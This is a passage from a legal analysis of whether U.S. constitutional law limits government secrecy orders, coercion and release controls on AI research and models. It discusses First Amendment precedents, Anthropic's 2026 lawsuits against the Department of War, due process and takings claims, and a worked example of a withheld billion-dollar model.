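If researchers who refuse to sign a secrecy agreement lose the right to do the work at all, the government is offering them only permission to do what they could previously do without it. If their signatures counted as consent, officials could obtain consent by banning any activity and exempting only those who sign. The Supreme Court warned against a similar move in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), writing that states cannot reduce the protection of professionals' speech simply by requiring a licence. A compulsory clearance would therefore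 be a licence, and a court should judge it as a prior restraint where it stopped people from writing or publishing.

The government's best reply is that it already vets people who do dangerous research. Since 2002, scientists who want access to anthrax and certain other pathogens have needed a security check involving the FBI. Nobody has established a general constitutional right to do experiments, as opposed to publishing their results. But the pathogen rules control physical samples, and a biologist may think and write about anthrax without any check. Mathematical research consists almost entirely of thinking and writing. A rule limiting who may use a particular unreleased model to attack encryption would be closer to the pathogen rules, and much easier to defend than a rule limiting who may study cryptography.

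The clearance system would also bring with it *Egan*'s rule against second-guessing a refusal, which makes sense for a job at a naval base but here would leave a private mathematician's career to a decision that no judge could fully review. Executive Order 12968, which governs eligibility, restricts clearances to American citizens with limited exceptions, so the doctoral student from abroad normally could not get one.

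### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The government has tried a gentler approach to cryptography before. After the failed secrecy orders against Davida and Nicolai, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, asked for a dialogue with academics, but distrust was high. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of a research proposal he had sent to the National Science Foundation. He refused the agency's money because he feared it would come with secrecy requirements.

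That year the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came from universities and from the mathematical, computing and engineering societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part. Davida and Martin Hellman, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, were both members. The group considered compulsory review, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system that would begin as a trial.

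Under the plan, the NSA would announce which kinds of papers it wanted to see. Authors could send it their manuscripts while also sharing them with colleagues. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as security allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee, with two members named by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser from nominations by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only make recommendations, and authors remained free to publish regardless. Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown any need for restraints on private research.

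Some researchers sent in papers, and the NSA returned most of them without objection. The arrangement seems to have faded without a formal end as the field grew and more authors published without submitting their papers first. Nobody had to test whether it was constitutional, because an author who ignored it faced no penalty.

The system worked less well for authors who did not control their own papers. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption software. Xerox sent it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish. Xerox had export business and government customers to consider, so it agreed to a request that an academic might have ignored. John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

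### Requests and threats

Officials may ask people not to publish, and may argue forcefully for it. Editors have long considered such requests and sometimes agreed to them. The First Amendment forbids officials from using threats to get the same result.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of works it considered unsuitable for the young. The notices thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books, and one distributor stopped selling them. The commission argued that it had only given advice and had no power to punish anyone, but the Court reasoned that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

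*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to a regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their legal violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). The Court unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. Judges must ask whether a reasonable company could understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, the official's power, how the company took the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A threat can be implicit, and an offer of leniency can count as a threat.

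*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard it can be to prove that government pressure caused a removal. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own rules and had begun enforcing them before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused particular removals. They also could not show that officials were likely to cause more soon.

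### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) concerns punishment for speech. American forces had used Claude, the company's model, since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.

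At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep other agencies and the department's partners from working with it, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

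Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and warned the company of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

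On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026, *The Orwell Card*). She said that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they could simply stop using Claude.

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company had engaged in protected speech on a matter of public concern, that this speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions, and that the sanctions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. The memorandum justifying the designation said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth finalized the designation, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.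 The government had also dropped its original claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already running on military systems.

The government argued that it had only objected to a contract term. Lin responded by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid First Amendment limits by targeting business relationships. But Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President lacked authority to issue his order, because it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

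The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. It also left a second designation in place, because Hegseth had used two statutes and Congress sends challenges under one of them directly to the D.C. Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court had refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September, a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

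| Measure | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| The President's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Lin set aside nine agencies' orders carrying it out and barred further enforcement |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement statute | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

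The government had 60 days to appeal against Lin's judgment, which put the deadline in late October (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there. It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) calls a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems. It can also bar Claude's use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

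The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The statute Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage by "any person", which fits an American supplier more easily. The second designation also applied only to what the Pentagon and its contractors buy for the Pentagon's own work, where the government has the most freedom. The judges disagreed about motive, however. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's commentary, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

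Katsas's reasoning could help an agency such as the NSA defend writing a publication ban into a contract, calling it essential and dropping any company that refused. But the term Anthropic rejected governed how the military could use a product. A ban on publishing a contractor's independent research would restrict speech outside the contract, so *Stanford* would be a closer precedent than the D.C. Circuit's decision.

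### The request to pause

The reported request that laboratories pause AI research on encryption cannot yet be placed on either side of the line between persuasion and coercion. Several important facts are unknown:

- whether the NSA made the request at all, since Barrett reports that it disputes this;
- who spoke to the companies, and in what words;
- whether anyone mentioned contracts, export licences or other consequences;
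- whether the companies would have paused anyway;
- whether they agreed to stop publishing as well as to stop the research.

An NSA official could lawfully explain the danger and ask the company to pause, however worried the official sounded, as long as the official accepted that the company could say no. Sam Altman's public support for government control of such work suggests that OpenAI, at least, may have needed little persuading. Anthropic and OpenAI had also brought their findings to the government themselves.

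Suppose instead that the official added that Commerce was still deciding what to do about the company's next model. Under *Vullo*, that could well be a threat. The NSA does not license AI companies, but the Rhode Island commission had no power to prosecute booksellers either. Even a polite request would carry more weight after the events of that year. The Pentagon had tried to drive away the company's customers in February, and Commerce had cut off two Anthropic models in June. The NSA was also reportedly a customer, having begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

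The context alone would probably not prove coercion. If it did, no official could ask Anthropic for anything, even help in a real emergency. A court would look for evidence linking the request to a consequence, such as a remark in a meeting or a change in how Commerce treated companies that refused.

A company that sued would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. It could easily do so if officials had wanted it to withhold a finished proof. But if they had asked it only to stop running a model on encryption problems, the government would say that the discussions concerned a dangerous experiment rather than speech.

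### The August framework

The same uncertainty surrounds the government's voluntary process for reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the White House finalized the framework on 1 August and has described it only in general terms. The group says the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not publish their code. If that is right, the company with the open-weights model may fall outside it.

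In August the group asked for the framework's contents, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have forced a quick answer. The parties reached an agreement that month, but it did not produce the key documents.

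Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any legislation, which companies can release products and which customers can have them. The framework's text would help test that claim. Participation would be voluntary if a developer could leave at any time without consequences, but if officials could respond to a departure by referring the developer to Commerce for export restrictions, the framework would look more like the notices in *Bantam Books*. Jeffrey Kessler's warning in July about developers who stay outside the process already suggests that kind of pressure.

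Even so, a developer would have to show that releasing or offering a model is protected speech, a question courts have not settled. The developer would have a stronger case if the framework stopped it from publishing its own account of the tests. The government would then cite any confidentiality agreement the company had signed. A company can give up First Amendment rights by contract, but the Supreme Court has required clear and compelling evidence that the waiver was voluntary, and a signature given under threat would not meet that standard.

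Protect Democracy's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit can at most force the government to release documents. The judge cannot declare the framework unlawful or order officials to stop using it. The government can also withhold classified passages and companies' confidential commercial information, and those exemptions might cover some of the most revealing parts.

### Who can sue when the company agrees

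A company that gives in to an unlawful threat can still sue over it. It rarely wants to, because it would be suing a regulator and customer whose goodwill it has just tried to keep. Anthropic sued the Pentagon when it stood to lose billions of dollars of 2026 revenue, but did not sue over the export directive.

In *Bantam Books* the distributor obeyed and the publishers sued. Their suit succeeded because they still wanted to speak and could show that the distributor had stopped selling particular books after an official notice. In the NSA episode, the companies that obeyed are also the speakers. The nearest equivalent to the Bantam publishers would be an outside co-author, such as a university cryptographer who helped write the encryption proof and wants to publish it. She would have a good claim if the company's emails showed that it withdrew the paper because of an official's threat.

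The company's own researchers are in a weaker position. Their employer usually owns the work and can keep it secret for any commercial reason, and the First Amendment does not limit a private employer. Like Merkle, they would have to show that the company would have let them publish if the government had stayed silent.

Readers have a right to receive information, but courts generally apply it only when a speaker is willing to share that information. Cryptographers who want to see the proof could not use this right to make Anthropic or OpenAI reveal it.

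A customer might have a stronger case. If a company closed a security researcher's account for probing encryption, as the NSA's reported limits on users might require, she could show a specific loss. *Murthy* would still be an obstacle, because a judge could not easily tell whether the closure resulted from the agency's policy or from the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding themselves.

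Plaintiffs can rarely recover money damages. The NRA lost its claim against Vullo personally in 2025, when an appeals court held that the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials have broader protection, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to allow damages suits against them for First Amendment retaliation. A plaintiff can therefore usually ask only for an order against future pressure, and under *Murthy* must show that more pressure is likely.

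## Fair notice, hearings and compensation

A secrecy scheme that complies with the First Amendment must also satisfy the Fifth, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to take private property for public use without just compensation. Mark and Scher analyse due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. Courts apply nearly the same due process tests under both amendments, so this rarely changes the answer. But their paper omits the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation.

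These Fifth Amendment rights are weaker than freedom of speech. No court has recognized a fundamental right to develop technology, and Mark and Scher expect judges to uphold limits on the AI business that have any rational basis. The Fifth Amendment might entitle a company to notice, a hearing and perhaps compensation, but it would rarely stop the government permanently.

### Knowing in advance what is secret

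A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its wording lets officials enforce it against whomever they like. Judges are stricter about vagueness when a law restricts speech, and more lenient when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's broad phrase "national defense" largely because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant intended or had reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. That requirement would give AI researchers little protection, because almost any published advance in AI helps some foreign nation.

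Suppose Congress made every "significant advance" in training efficiency born secret. The university team finishes a test run that seems to show a tenfold saving, and by the next morning the doctoral student has told three friends. The student has disclosed a secret only if the method works, and nobody will know for weeks whether it does. The result may be a fluke, or the saving may disappear in larger models. By contrast, a physicist calculating a warhead's yield can tell from the subject alone that the work is probably secret.

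A rule that applies only after written notice avoids most of this trouble, because the team learns from an official's order which method is restricted. But the notice may come too late.

The notice must also specify what the order covers. *Patent Secrecy Orders* (Maune, 2012) explains that a patent secrecy order covers "any material information relevant to this application", and that the inventor may not disclose it even to employees who did not already know of the invention. The 1980 U.S. House committee report adds that the patent office considered an order binding even after the inventor had abandoned the application. Researchers under a similar order could not be sure whether they could legally publish their next paper on the same model.

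Written notice does not prevent arbitrary enforcement. The House committee called the standard for patent secrecy orders, "detrimental to the national security", "subjective and absolute", and gave the example of barnacle-resistant hull paint. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that a patent application for the Navy's paint would deserve a secrecy order. Years later the Navy developed another such paint, which could keep hulls clean for up to five years, and advertised it to commercial licensees without any secrecy order. An AI statute would be safer from challenge if officials had to describe the expected damage, as they must when they classify the government's own information.

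### A hearing for a finished model

Due process protects only what a person already has some claim to. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university did not renew a professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because the contract gave him no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a second year. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company probably has no protected interest in a model it has not built, though money already spent could complicate this. They advise Congress to define when a licence creates an entitlement and to let licences expire. A company with a finished model is in a stronger position than Roth because it already owns the weights and today needs no general licence to release them.

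To decide how much procedure the government owes, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let officials stop a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Judges weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

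Suppose the Commerce Department orders a company to withhold a finished model indefinitely because federal testers found that it could break into hospital networks. The company's interest is large because, like Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. Delay also hurts an AI company more than most, since a model withheld for six months before a hearing may be obsolete by the time the company wins.

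There is also a considerable risk of a mistake. The testers may have switched off the model's safeguards, or overlooked a rival's public model that does the same thing. The company could point out such mistakes within days if it saw the results, so giving it a chance to reply would be useful and impose little burden.

The government's interest is very strong if the testers are right, but a temporary hold protects the hospitals just as well if the company gets a hearing while it lasts. The best balance is therefore an immediate hold, written reasons within a day or two, and a decision within about two weeks by someone who did not issue the order. An indefinite ban with no hearing should fail the test.

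The government's actions in 2026 fell well short of this. Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with its June letter. In the separate Pentagon dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found in March that the sanctions probably violated due process because Anthropic had received no notice or opportunity to respond beforehand.

A company that is restricted while its rivals sell equally capable models might also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". She had to show that the difference had no rational basis. Mark and Scher think AI companies will rarely be able to show this, but they still advise regulators to document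 their reasons.

### When the hearing can come afterwards

Officials normally have to hold the hearing before they act. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the damage, and refused to consider whether they were at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state must hold a hearing on whether a driver might have been at fault before suspending the licence. But officials may act first in an emergency, and Mark and Scher cite the seizure of diseased food. They argue that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than diseased food, so a court would probably let the government act before hearing the developer.

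Whether officials can wait for a hearing depends on how soon the danger arrives as well as how great it is. They cannot wait if the company in the open-weights case plans to upload its model tonight, but they can if it has offered to hold the weights for a month. A remote service falls in between, because the company can shut it down but users keep any attack code the service has already written for them.

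A hearing held after the government acts also has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but ruled for the trainer because the state did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

The appeal process for patent secrecy orders would be a poor model. The patent office's rules require inventors to petition the office before they can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, although the House committee noted that Congress had removed a similar requirement from the bill before passing it. Three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, but officials withdrew each order before the Secretary decided the appeal, so there were no rulings for other inventors to use.

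### Evidence the company cannot see

A hearing helps little if the test results are classified. The closest precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), as summarized by Justia. Citing national security, President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell four wind-farm projects it had bought in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that he had deprived Ralls of property without due process. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see the classified evidence.

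The government later produced documents, but by late 2014 it had not changed its decision to make Ralls sell, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. An AI company might similarly receive press articles while the test that decided its case stayed secret.

Officials can usually disclose more than that. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a different appeals court said the Treasury should have given a charity whose assets it had frozen an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or let a lawyer with a clearance see it. The charity still lost, because the judges thought neither step would have changed the result. For an AI model, a useful summary would give the version tested, the safeguards in place, the type of target and the success rate. The company could then repeat the test without learning which flaws the NSA had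 used.

In a lawsuit, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report, which became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

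The head of the department must personally claim the state secrets privilege, and a judge decides whether disclosing the evidence would pose a real danger. If the judge accepts the claim, the case continues without the evidence, or ends if the parties cannot litigate it fairly that way. This usually favours the side that benefits from the status quo. A company that sues to lift a secrecy order, for example, may lose its case and remain under the order. But if the law requires the government to ask a court for the order, officials who withhold their evidence may not get one. Criminal defendants have more protection, because the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge dismiss charges if the government refuses to disclose what the defence needs and a summary would not be an adequate substitute.

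Two inventors' lawsuits suggest that an AI company could probably get a closed trial about what its model can do, but not about how the NSA uses it. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an inventor sought compensation for a secrecy order, and the government said a trial would reveal secrets. A federal appeals court allowed a closed trial, reasoning that Congress must have expected one when it promised compensation for secret inventions. But in *Clift v. United States* (1979), the same court refused to let the inventor of a coding device search the government's cryptographic records for proof that it had used his idea. Unlike Halpern, who already knew the secret in his case, Clift was seeking access to the government's secrets.

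### Trade secrets as property

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* is the leading case on secret information as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency disclose much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law treats as property.

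Whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, and using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before October 1972, and after September 1978 it knew the new terms when it submitted data.

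*Monsanto* would help an AI company that gave its weights to federal testers under a promise of secrecy if the testers then passed the weights to a rival. It helps much less against an order to withhold a model, because the core of a trade secret is the right to keep others out, and a company under such an order keeps that right. The Court added that Monsanto could not have successfully challenged the government's power to restrict pesticide sales, since everyone in business has to bear such limits.

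Restrictions on publication fit takings law even worse. A company that publishes its method destroys its own trade secret, so an order against publication preserves that property. The training paper was intended to give its method away. Under an order, the researchers would lose recognition and perhaps jobs, but probably nothing a court would call property.

The government must nearly always pay when it physically takes property, including movable property. The Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). When the government only restricts how property is used, courts normally consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), Congress had banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those in old artefacts. Dealers could still own them, donate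 them or charge people to see them, and the Court found no taking. A company that may use its model internally but not sell access to it is in much the same position.

Even a successful claim would not get the model released, because under *Monsanto* courts will not stop a lawful taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards, normally in the Court of Federal Claims.

### What inventors have been paid

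Congress did promise compensation to inventors under patent secrecy orders. The U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* sets out the procedure:

1. The patent office tells the inventor that it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order.
2. The inventor claims compensation from the agency that asked for the order, either for the damage it caused or for the government's use of the invention.
3. The agency may settle the whole claim. If they cannot agree, it may pay up to 75 per cent of what it thinks the claim is worth.
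4. The inventor can sue for the rest.

An inventor who never applied to the agency can instead wait for the patent and then sue. Someone who breaks the secrecy order can forfeit every claim based on the invention.

Few inventors have collected any compensation. The House committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, or roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders. Maune calculates that only nine led to any payment. The table draws on both sources and on the later cases discussed below.

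| Inventor and invention | Main basis of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farrand Optical, bombsight | Government use | Refused an offer of $30,000 in 1954; a court later awarded royalties |
| ITT, radar (1961) | Government use | $1 million, plus up to $2.9 million in licence fees over 12 years |
| General Electric, radar (1977) | Government use | $400,000, plus $875,000 for a permanent licence |
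| Constant, vehicle identification (1982) | Lost business | Nothing |
| Weiss, sensors in aircraft wings (2001) | Lost business | Nothing |
| Linick, guided munitions (2012) | Lost business; $2.5 million sought | Nothing |
| Honeywell (2012) | Government use | Held entitled to $1.8 million |
| Damnjanovic (2015) | Damage from secrecy orders | $63,000 in a settlement |

Inventors have done much better when the government used their invention than when it only kept it secret. *Linick v. USA* (2012), a case in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, shows why. James Linick, an engineer, had sold patents on course-correcting artillery shells to the Swedish company Bofors for $2 million. After secrecy orders stopped him from disclosing his improvements, he claimed $2.5 million in lost sales. The Army took nearly three years to answer. The court required proof of actual damage and found that the Army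 and several arms companies had shown no serious interest even before the first order.

Maune objects that an inventor can hardly prove demand for an invention that no one is allowed to hear about. He proposes an independent board to set payments and a two-year deadline for agencies to respond. The objection is sound for inventors without a product, but Linick had several years to find a buyer before the first secrecy order.

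The Honeywell award covered government use before the patent issued, Courthouse News reports. In the Damnjanovic case, two Michigan inventors also made a First Amendment claim. The judge rejected it because the Air Force had already lifted the secrecy orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016). The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret*, thinks such outcomes are deliberate attempts to avoid setting a precedent on the constitutional issue.

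An AI company would find it easier to prove its losses than Linick did, because it has customers, contracts and sales figures for its previous model. But the Invention Secrecy Act covers only patent applicants, so without a new statute the company would have to bring an ordinary takings claim.

### A billion-dollar model

In an invented example, a company spends $1 billion training a model, and the government then bars its release for a year but lets the company use it internally. After running costs, the company expected to earn $1.5 billion from customers in the first year, $0.5 billion in the second, and nothing after that. Internal use is worth another $0.3 billion with or without the order.

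| Billions of dollars | No order | One-year order |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, first year | 1.5 | 0 |
| Customers, second year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Internal use | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The order costs the company $1.5 billion, or 65 per cent of the model's value. The $1 billion training bill is not part of that loss, because the company had to pay it with or without the order. The bill matters mainly as evidence of how much the company had invested expecting to sell the model.

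A loss of 65 per cent would probably not be enough to count as a taking. The Supreme Court has upheld land restrictions that cut the land's value by about 75 per cent in one case and more than 90 per cent in another. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

The company's expectations might still decide the case. If it began training in 2024, it could argue that no federal law required permission to release a model. If it began after Commerce shut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, it could hardly argue that the restriction was unexpected. The company would have its strongest claim if the NSA took a copy of the weights and ran the model for its own purposes while forbidding the company to sell it. Because the government would then be using the property, it would probably owe at least a reasonable licence fee.

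Congress could also choose to pay when the Constitution does not require it. If Congress copied the patent rule, an agency that accepted the $1.5 billion figure but could not reach a settlement could pay at most $1.125 billion, and the company would have to sue for the other $375 million.

### Danger as a limit on ownership

The government's best defence is that nobody ever had a right to endanger the public, so an order forbidding it takes no property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront land, the Supreme Court gave the example of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order the owner to remove the plant without compensation, even if that eliminated the land's only productive use. A government lawyer would say the same of a model found to be capable of shutting down hospitals. On this view, the company in the example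 had no right to the $1.5 billion, because it could earn that money only by selling a model that was too dangerous to sell.

The Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) gives this argument some support. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, the Justice Department ruled that bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost continuously, were machine guns. Owners had to destroy or surrender them. The court held that the government owed the owners no compensation, because a 1986 statute had banned machine guns before anyone made these devices and so had always limited the owners' title.

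But the judges relied on a specific earlier law, and no such law forbids releasing a powerful AI model. They left open whether public safety alone defeats a claim, and noted a problem with holding that it does. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes property for public use, and the Supreme Court has defined public use as broadly as the government's power to protect the public. If every exercise of that power were exempt, it is hard to see when the government would ever have to pay. Even so, Judge Wallach, whose separate opinion appears in Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions & Orders* (2021), would have ruled against the owners on public safety grounds.

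The owners in *McCutchen* had also accepted the Justice Department's reading of the 1986 law as correct. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that reading and held that bump stocks are not machine guns.

The defence is strong against the company in the open-weights case if tests show that its model can break into hospital computer systems and that anyone could remove its safeguards. It is much weaker if the company could make the model safe with a new filter, as Anthropic did with Fable in under three weeks, because a year-long ban would then also block months of harmless sales. The judge would need to see the test results to decide which situation applies, and the government might say they are secret.
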